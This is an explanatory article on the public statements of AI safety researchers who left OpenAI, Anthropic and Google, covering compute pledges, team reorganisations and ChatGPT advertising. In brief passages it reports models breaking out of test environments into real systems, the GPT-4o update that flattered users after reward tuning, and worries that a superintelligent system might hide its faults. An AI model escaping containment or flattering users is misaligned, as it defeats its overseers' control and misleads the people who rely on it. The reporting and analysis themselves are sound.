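# Why AI safety researchers say they left: the recurring reasons in their public statements

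## Who left, and where they explained themselves

Since 2023, several researchers have resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most held jobs meant to keep those models from doing harm. They explained why they left in social media posts, essays and press interviews, and a few later did so under oath. Their reasons overlap a good deal but are not all the same.

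Two of the best-known resignations show how much the departures vary. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, posted a thread on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line quoted at the top of *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He then joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon did not work on safety. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He left the industry entirely, according to *They're 'playing with our lives'* (The Brussels Times, 2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post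 quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Leike's thread and more than 100 million within days for Coxon's post, and calls Leike's earlier thread "nearly identical". That overstates the similarity. Leike thought OpenAI was spending its effort on the wrong things, and told its staff he was counting on them to change the culture. Coxon thought people at Anthropic already understood the danger and were racing anyway. A better-run company would fix much of the problem if Leike was right, but it might not if Coxon was.

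### The companies and their safety staff

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Frontier labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which does most of this work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

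Safety staff at these companies do different jobs. Some test a model before release to find out whether it could help someone do serious damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says that in August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson denied a report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for this testing, and listed research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI's ability to improve itself. Other staff try to stop people from misusing released models, write the safety reports published at launch, or study how chatbots affect users' mental health. Policy staff ask whether the company and the rest of the world are prepared for future AI. A person's job influences their complaints, so someone who tests models before launch is likely to talk about deadlines, and someone doing long-term research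 about equipment and staff.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is hard because developers train a model on data and feedback and then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers still had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported.

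Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines it in economic terms, as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) objected that the company had never made clear how it would know it had built AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. It makes alignment harder because people can check the work of a system about as capable as they are, but nobody has a reliable way to check the work of one more capable than every reviewer. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve that problem before such a system arrived. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both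 men left.

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, comes up in several of the statements. Alignment researchers need it because they learn mostly by experiment, training models and then probing them, and a chip running their experiment cannot also serve a customer or train the next product. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Superalignment. Lawfare points out that this was a serious promise, because computing power is the company's main expense.

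### The departures in order

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He was not safety staff either, but people compared later exits to his.

In 2024, most of the departures were from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in the spring, and Sutskever and Leike followed in May. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. By then, according to Fortune, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. His close colleague Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked on policy, left soon after. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January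 2025 that he had left.

The next cluster of departures came in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter with footnotes and said he meant to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in *The New York Times* that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* called such public resignations "loud quitting".

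In July 2026, Josh Achiam and Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI within days of each other. Achiam was its "chief futurist" and had led its Mission Alignment team, and Heidecke was its head of safety systems. Gizmodo compared safety leadership at OpenAI to the drummer's job in the spoof rock band Spinal Tap, but acknowledged having no direct evidence of a sinister reason for Heidecke's exit. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, spoke of faster training, shorter release cycles and "bigger coordination challenges around safety".

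Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, followed in October with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

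### Posts, essays, interviews and sworn evidence

A post published on departure gives the author's words in full, before hindsight or a lawsuit can colour them. But it is short, and nobody gets to ask questions. Some posts were also first written for a different audience. Futurism reported that Campbell sent her message to colleagues on Slack, the company's internal chat, days before she published it on her Substack newsletter. People write differently to colleagues they like than to the press. A post can also conceal a lot. Sutskever and Leike ran the same team and left in the same week, yet Sutskever's farewell said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". A reader with only that sentence would not guess that anything was wrong, and it does not establish why he left.

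Essays give the author room to argue. In Constantin's (2026) summary, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson explains what troubled him and proposes that AI companies learn from nuclear power plants and use layers of backup, so that one human error cannot end in disaster. Essays are the best source for how a person's reasons fit together, but a weaker one for what happened on a given day, because an essayist chooses events that support the argument.

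An interview can bring out details that a public post leaves out, though the reporter chooses the questions and decides what to print. The day after his post, Coxon told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what pressure to race would do later. He also said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. None of this contradicts the post, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives a more exact account of what he was alleging than the post alone does.

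Sworn evidence comes later, sometimes by years. A court declaration is a written statement signed under penalty of perjury, so witnesses take care over dates, documents and who said what. But lawyers for one side have usually helped to draft it, and it covers what their case needs. Under cross-examination, a witness has to answer the other side's lawyer, who tries to separate what the witness saw from what the witness heard from somebody else. Nothing else in the record is as good for testing a factual claim, but such evidence can be a rather poor guide to why someone left, since the lawyers ask about the lawsuit and not the resignation. Testimony to a legislature is also given under oath, though the questioners are politicians and may be friendly.

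Companies have also replied to these statements. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, answered Leike in a joint note on X, saying they would accept release delays if a model had not met their safety bar. After Robinson's essay, a spokesperson listed tighter security, more outside testing and better live monitoring. In such replies, companies describe what they are doing now but seldom address the specific complaint, so readers often cannot tell whether the company disputes it.

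### Whom the record leaves out

This material covers only people who chose to speak and felt free to. Fortune (2024) interviewed Kokotajlo about the researchers who had left OpenAI that year. It named eight besides Sutskever and Leike, and Kokotajlo could only guess at their reasons. People who left quietly may have had the same complaints or none at all. Some people with the same fears also stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, but he kept his job. So fear of catastrophe cannot by itself explain why people resign. Coxon and Hubinger must differ in some other way, perhaps in whether they think they can do more good inside or outside an AI company.

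Most of the statements come from former OpenAI staff. Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes before Coxon. One explanation is that OpenAI treated its safety staff worse. Another is that it hired many people who cared about catastrophic risk and then grew very quickly into a consumer business, which would cause quarrels under almost any management. The number of exits doesn't show which explanation is right, and there is too little material on Google to say much about it. *New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to a summary in the Chinese column 不懂经 (2026), titled *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司*, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside.

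Press coverage tends to dramatise these statements, and it gets some details wrong. Müller (2026), in *The world is in peril*, called Sharma Anthropic's "head of AI safety", though Sharma led only one of its safety teams, the one for safeguards research. The Brussels Times quoted Coxon in its headline as saying "playing with our lives", but his phrase, quoted later in the same article, was "gambling with our lives". Axios called Coxon a whistleblower over an interview in which he reported no specific wrongdoing at Anthropic. Accounts also disagree on whether he posted on Monday or Tuesday (8 September was a Tuesday). Some reporters have tired of such posts, and one in Fortune (2026) began an article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". A large audience doesn't show that a statement is true either. Lichtenberg points out that a claim can spread because people keep encountering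 it, whether or not it is true, and that Coxon posted when Americans had already turned against data centres.

Staff whom OpenAI dismissed may well be right about the company, but they did not choose to leave, so their cases cannot show what makes a person give up a secure job. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. In October 2026 it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, but OpenAI denies that safety concerns or speaking out played any part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Resignations and dismissals are not always easy to tell apart. When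 Sutskever resigned, many people already wondered whether OpenAI had pushed him out.

### The reasons that recur

The people who did choose to go, and said why, return to the same few reasons, often to several in one text.

- The company put products ahead of safety, which was Leike's charge against OpenAI.
- Managers promised a safety team resources, above all compute, and the team did not get them.
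- Launches came too fast for proper safety review; Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next".
- Staff stopped trusting the people in charge, and 不懂经 takes this to be what changed for the eight former employees, who had known about the dangers when they joined.
- What the company told the public about safety did not match what its employees saw inside.
- No company is ready for AI far more capable than today's, however good its intentions.
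- A researcher can speak and publish more freely from outside, which was Hinton's reason for leaving Google and part of Brundage's for leaving OpenAI, where he concluded "I think I can be more effective externally", in the words quoted by PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.
- Some of those who left say that safety had nothing to do with it, and that they wanted a change of work or of life.

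## The claim that products came before safety

Jan Leike, who led a research team at OpenAI, made the best-known version of this complaint in May 2024. He thought the company was neglecting work like his. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig, who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, objected to one product decision, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was mostly a prediction, whereas Leike's was about something he said had already happened. There is now some evidence on whether her prediction is coming true.

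### Leike's thread

Leike posted his thread on 17 May 2024, the day after he left the job. He had joined OpenAI believing that nowhere else was better for safety research on superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. But Goldman and Kahn quote him as saying that he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities" for "quite some time", until they reached "a breaking point". Leike could report the disagreement as fact because he took part in it, but he did not say when it began, which leaders were involved or which decision ended it.

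He then said OpenAI should instead spend "much more of our bandwidth" preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed the work he had in mind, which Axios quotes in full. The list included security, which here largely means stopping thieves from copying a model, and monitoring, which means watching what a model does and what people do with it. It also included preparedness, OpenAI's name for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand people who deliberately try to trick it. He also listed safety in general, alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society.

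The Decoder took "bandwidth" to mean computing power. In offices the word usually means people's time and attention, and that wider meaning fits better because Leike complained about compute separately. Much of the work he listed belonged to other teams, so it is hard to read the thread as only a manager's request for a bigger budget, although he did want more for his own team.

How much bandwidth is enough is a matter of judgment. Leike then expressed a fear, writing that these problems were hard and that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". He returned to facts when he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

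Leike's claim that safety culture had taken "a backseat" to "shiny products" is partly a matter of opinion, though he phrased it as a report of events. Two honest colleagues could attend the same meetings and disagree about it. Leike did not name a launch that went ahead over an objection or a test that anyone skipped. He did say that the change had happened "over the past years", so he was describing a long-term shift.

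At the end he told his former colleagues to "feel the AGI", company slang for taking seriously the idea that AGI is coming. He also said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change that OpenAI needed, using the engineers' word for releasing a product. His advice suggests he thought the company could still change.

Even if Leike's thread is entirely accurate, it shows only that a senior insider lost a long argument about priorities. OpenAI may have devoted too few resources to safety, or just fewer than Leike wanted. He was well placed to judge, but he also led one of the teams competing for those resources.

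### Hitzig's essay on advertising

Hitzig left OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the week the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). *The New York Times* published her essay two days later, and the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it. She had worked at OpenAI for two years, and wrote that it seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

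Hitzig wrote, "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical," and she accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can pay for it. But users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God, she argued, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. She called the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent" and warned that ads built on it could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand, let alone prevent.

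OpenAI had already tried to answer this worry that January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), where it promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those principles, but she worried about later versions because OpenAI was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

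The way OpenAI sells ads helps explain those incentives. Advertisers bid in an auction and pay per view or per click, and the system picks ads mainly for their relevance to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). So OpenAI has more ad space to sell when people chat more, and it can probably charge more when ads draw on more of what users have revealed. Managers trying to meet revenue targets could relax one rule at a time until the ads manipulate users, even if nobody at the company wants that.

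Hitzig's example was Facebook, which in its early years promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. The company later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, found that privacy changes the company said would give users more control had given them less. Hitzig blamed gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*, an article in The Atlantic, had already made the comparison in June 2024, after the former OpenAI employee William Saunders and 12 others signed a letter saying that AI companies could not be trusted.

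Facebook is a single case, and Hitzig chose it because it fits her argument. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, so it depends less on ads than Facebook did, and the pressure to loosen its rules should be weaker, at least for now. Hitzig had less support for her suggestion that the erosion of those rules had already begun. She wrote that it "has been reported" that OpenAI optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering, but she did not claim to have seen this herself.

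Most of the last part of the essay is about how else to pay for AI. Hitzig rejected the choice between ads and a product that only the rich can afford, and offered three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI for work once done by employees could pay a surcharge to subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else, much as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
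- OpenAI could keep the ads but accept a board with binding power over which conversations it may use for targeting. Independent experts would sit on it alongside representatives of the users.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. Her model was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

The surcharge would be hard for one company to adopt alone, since business customers could move to a cheaper rival. The telecom fund works because the law requires every carrier to pay. A binding board needs no such law, and it addresses her main worry most directly because the company could no longer rewrite the rules by itself.

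### What happened to the advertising rules

OpenAI loosened its ad rules within months. In January it said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" during the test. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, and that it changed the ad rules four times between March and August. A new privacy policy dated 30 April allowed OpenAI to receive purchase data from advertisers and to share user information with outside marketing partners for ad targeting. The trade site PPC Land (2026) reported that the company had an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for the year.

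By the end of August the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains that in some countries, depending on a user's settings, the system could also draw on context from beyond the current conversation. In September the company began testing "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that businesses pay for and users can talk to after clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries.

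Hitzig predicted roughly this direction, but she also predicted something worse than looser rules. The ban on health topics was a condition of the first test, not one of OpenAI's five principles, and the company changed it in a published policy. The rules still keep ads away from conversations about personal and mental health, and from users in distress over problems such as grief, loneliness or debt. One survey found ads on nearly 29 percent of commercial healthcare prompts, but Search Engine Journal cautions that these were shopping queries and that the result does not show OpenAI broke its rules.

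The most important promise is that ads do not affect answers, and there is no evidence that OpenAI has broken it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company chooses ads in a separate system from the one that writes replies. In March OpenAI also reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company chose the measures, and people can keep trusting a product while its owner learns to exploit them. Facebook also took years to weaken its promises, so eight months of ads is too short a time to tell whether Hitzig was right.

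### Staff, compute and attention

Leike and Hitzig were describing two effects of the same pressure. Safety and product work compete for the same engineers, chips and executives' time, but only product work brings in revenue. A successful product attracts customers who want more of it, while the harm that safety work prevents is hard to quantify in a budget. A company could therefore shift towards products even if everyone in charge cared about safety.

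OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed part of this. He told the newsletter taekim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had been short of compute for years and that its "most intense internal conversations" were about how to divide it. When an image generator went viral in March 2025, the company took compute away from research to keep the product running. "That was really sacrificing the future for the present," he said, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo. He was talking about research in general, so safety research may have lost no more than any other kind.

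Executives can also redirect the whole company's attention at short notice. On 2 December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. It postponed several projects, and PPC Land notes that advertising was one of them. OpenAI was still putting one commercial product ahead of another, although the one it delayed was the more lucrative idea.

OpenAI provides the clearest example of how product measures can crowd out other concerns. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and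 thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the company believes the new score, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, the standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process. It relied on those results over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

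OpenAI had trained a model to please its users, which gives some support to Hitzig's suspicion about flattery, but it did so about nine months before the first ads. A company that competes for users has reason to please them whether or not it sells advertising, so removing the ads would not remove the pressure. The alternatives in her essay address who pays for AI and who controls the data, and would do less to reduce that pressure.

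### What OpenAI said in reply

Sam Altman first answered Leike in a short post. He agreed that "we have a lot more to do" and said OpenAI was committed to doing it, according to the text preserved in Brockman's *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. The longer note he and Brockman published on 18 May was more defensive.

Altman and Brockman made three points about OpenAI's record and plans, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints in full. First, they said OpenAI had warned the world about AGI and called for international governance before such calls were popular. Second, they said it had laid the foundations for releasing models safely, and had kept improving GPT-4's behaviour and its checks for abuse since launch, using "lessons learned from deployment". Third, they said the future would be harder than the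 past, so safety work had to keep improving to "match the stakes of each new model". They expected AI systems that act on a user's behalf to need "an enormous amount of foundational work" before release.

Altman and Brockman did not dispute that there had been a long disagreement, and they did not mention compute or the end of the Superalignment team. They gave no figures for how much of OpenAI's effort went into safety. Neowin fairly called the note "long-winded and vague", but it does contain an argument. Altman and Brockman wrote that "there's no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" can help show the way. In other words, they argued that OpenAI learns how to make AI safe partly by building it and letting people use it.

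According to Axios, Altman and OpenAI chose to release the technology widely because they believed this would let people get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. If they were right, a product launch is also a safety experiment, and a lab that kept its models to itself would learn about the problems later, when the models were more powerful.

The flattery episode supports this argument. Within days, use by millions of people revealed a problem that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished, and then added tests for flattery to its launch process. OpenAI also said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, which a laboratory probably could not have learned without releasing anything.

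But the argument works best for harms that show up quickly and can be reversed. OpenAI could restore the older GPT-4o, for example. Leike was worried about machines smarter than the people supervising them, and such a system might hide its faults until it was too late to withdraw it. Learning from releases also requires people with the time and authority to act on what they learn, and Leike complained that OpenAI put too little effort into that kind of work.

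OpenAI also argues that products pay for the mission. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, and researchers who want to study the dangers of the most capable models need someone to build them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI's structure had to make room for "the commercial development that needs to happen". This is a serious point, because a lab with no revenue could not have offered the Superalignment team a fifth of its compute.

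However, revenue supports safety only if some of it is spent on safety work. When OpenAI explained what ad money would help fund, it listed the infrastructure behind the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT and further improvements in the "intelligence and capabilities" of its models, but not safety research. The omission proves little, because money can move around inside a company. Still, more income does not automatically lead to more safety research, and it also pays for more capable models, which need more safety research.

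### Telling a change of priorities from growth

A company that suddenly has hundreds of millions of customers will hire many people to serve them. If it grows from 200 staff to 2,000 while its safety team grows from 20 to 60, the team triples but its share of the staff falls from 10 percent to 3. That is ordinary growth if most of the new staff work in sales and customer support, but Leike's complaint looks much stronger if most of them are researchers making models more capable. The relevant measures are therefore safety researchers' share of all researchers and whether the company fills safety posts when people leave.

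The public evidence on staff is thin. The departures of 2024 were a heavy loss, but they do not show whether OpenAI replaced the people who left. Chloé Bakalar's departure in July 2026, after less than a year, is a clearer but much smaller case. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn’t Replaced*, an anonymous source told the *Financial Times* that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had not replaced her. One unfilled post could mean a change of priorities or only a reorganisation.

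Safety's share of research chips is the useful measure of compute, since the number of chips serving customers grows with the number of customers. OpenAI does not publish that share. The best evidence comes from people who told Fortune that managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra capacity. A refusal is stronger evidence than a falling percentage, because it means that someone asked for resources and was denied them.

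The most telling evidence would be a decision to launch for commercial reasons after safety staff had objected and managers had understood the objection. The flattery update comes close, but the doubts came from expert testers who disliked the model's tone and style, and none of them had specifically warned of flattery. A fair assessment would also have to count launches that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of safety concerns, and outsiders seldom hear about those.

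Altman and Brockman themselves said that safety work has to match the stakes of each new model, which is a stricter test than whether safety kept its share of resources. By that test, safety work must grow as the models become more capable, and a team that only kept its existing staff and chips would be falling behind.

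## The claim that promised resources never arrived

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever said the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, and people who knew its work said it had never received close to that much. Their claim has been hard to prove because OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20 percent.

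### The wording of the pledge

Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. They first had to find a way to train it on tasks too difficult for people to grade. They also had to search it for hidden faults and test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the methods caught them. This work required training and running large models repeatedly. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

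OpenAI based the amount on the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promise did not grow with the company. It also promised the compute to the problem rather than to one team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could reasonably count chips that other teams used for the same purpose toward the promise.

If C is the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the pledge taken literally comes to 0.2C in total, or 0.05C a year if spread evenly over the four years. A more generous reading is 0.2C every year. The popular reading is 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has each year. If OpenAI used C in the first year of the pledge, 3C in the second and 9C in the third, a tripling assumed only for simplicity, that would be 0.2C, 0.6C and 1.8C.

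| Year | OpenAI's compute (assumed) | 0.2C spread over four years | 0.2C every year | 20% of each year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.05C (5%) | 0.2C (20%) | 0.2C (20%) |
| 2 | 3C | 0.05C (1.7%) | 0.2C (6.7%) | 0.6C (20%) |
| 3 | 9C | 0.05C (0.6%) | 0.2C (2.2%) | 1.8C (20%) |

Under the popular reading of the pledge, alignment researchers would get 36 times as much compute by the third year as under the literal one. Journalists often use the popular reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, for example, describes a pledge of "20% of the company's compute". OpenAI has encouraged this reading. ConductAtlas, an outside monitoring service, recorded one of the company's safety pages in May 2026. The text in its *Superalignment Research Commitment* still had OpenAI "committing 20% of our compute" and referred to a Superalignment team that the company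 had dissolved two years earlier, so the page may have been out of date.

### What the team asked for and what it got

In his resignation thread, Leike complained about compute and said it was getting "harder and harder to get this crucial research done", but he didn't mention the 20 percent OpenAI had pledged. The claim that OpenAI broke this pledge comes mainly from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

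They also said executives routinely refused the team's requests for more compute. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular share was far below what they understood OpenAI to have pledged. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects, but these were the requests that executives usually turned down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

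OpenAI did not deny or explain the refusals at the time. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and the company did not immediately reply to Quartz.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. They may also have been inclined to interpret the pledge in the team's favour. OODA Loop published a similar account that month from one person from the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

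Even if everything the sources said is true, it does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its word. The team existed for only ten months of the four years, so on the literal reading it was due about 4 percent of C by then, or less if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later. One source told Kahn that nobody had said whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so it is impossible to tell whether it got even the 4 percent.

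The refusals are harder to excuse because, if executives meant to deliver the compute later, they could have told the team when to expect it. They did not, and they dissolved the team with more than three years left in the pledge. OpenAI may have kept the promise through other teams, but it has not published figures showing that it did.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and the staff forced his return. Sutskever never went back to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over chips. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI had let a public commitment depend on one man's standing with his colleagues. The sixth account is worse for the company because it suggests that OpenAI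 never arranged to meet the pledge.

OpenAI was short of chips for everyone, so neglect of safety is not the only possible explanation. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the company had also refused or cut requests from researchers working on projects other than language models, and that its image and video generation teams lacked resources. Mark Chen, the research chief, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research. Those complaints came later than Superalignment's, but they make it plausible that executives favoured the main language models over everything else rather than singling out safety. Still, Superalignment, unlike the image generation team, had a public promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and such a promise matters most when compute is scarce.

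### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, in the first of several reorganisations. It told the team's roughly 25 members that it was reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold their work into its broader research efforts. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the alternative was to keep the researchers "cloistered".

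OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. In his farewell message to colleagues, which the newsletter Obsolete published in full, he said the team's economists would work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest would join various other teams. Some projects would pass to a Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. Brundage did not say why the company could not appoint a new leader and keep the team together.

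In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", the post he gave up in July. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI called the change routine restructuring, common at fast-growing companies, and said the staff would continue doing similar work. Mission Alignment did a very different job from Superalignment, though some journalists have described it as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", in a statement quoted by Data Phoenix. Closing it reduced OpenAI's alignment research much less than closing Superalignment did.

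In July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke left, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job as interim head of safety systems. Chen told staff that safety would have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Changing who the safety teams reported to was a smaller step than dissolving them. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

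In August, OpenAI denied a *Financial Times* report about its Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. Engadget apologised for repeating the report in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and concluded that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The dispute is partly about what counts as a team, since The Next Web notes that nobody disputes that different senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. This arrangement was not entirely new, as an OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work.

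### The case for spreading safety staff across the company

OpenAI has a serious argument for these changes. Its February 2026 *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that responsible development needs safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can spot a bad training signal while it is still easy to change. They might have caught the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A separate team may not see the model until shortly before launch, when even a small change can delay the release. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where staff file warnings and nobody acts on them.

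Critics answer that safety staff inside a research division have less independence and less power to delay or block a product. The manager who decides their pay and promotion also wants the model finished. Glaese's new title covers both sides of that conflict. She may handle it well, but a researcher who disagrees with her has to appeal to someone above her.

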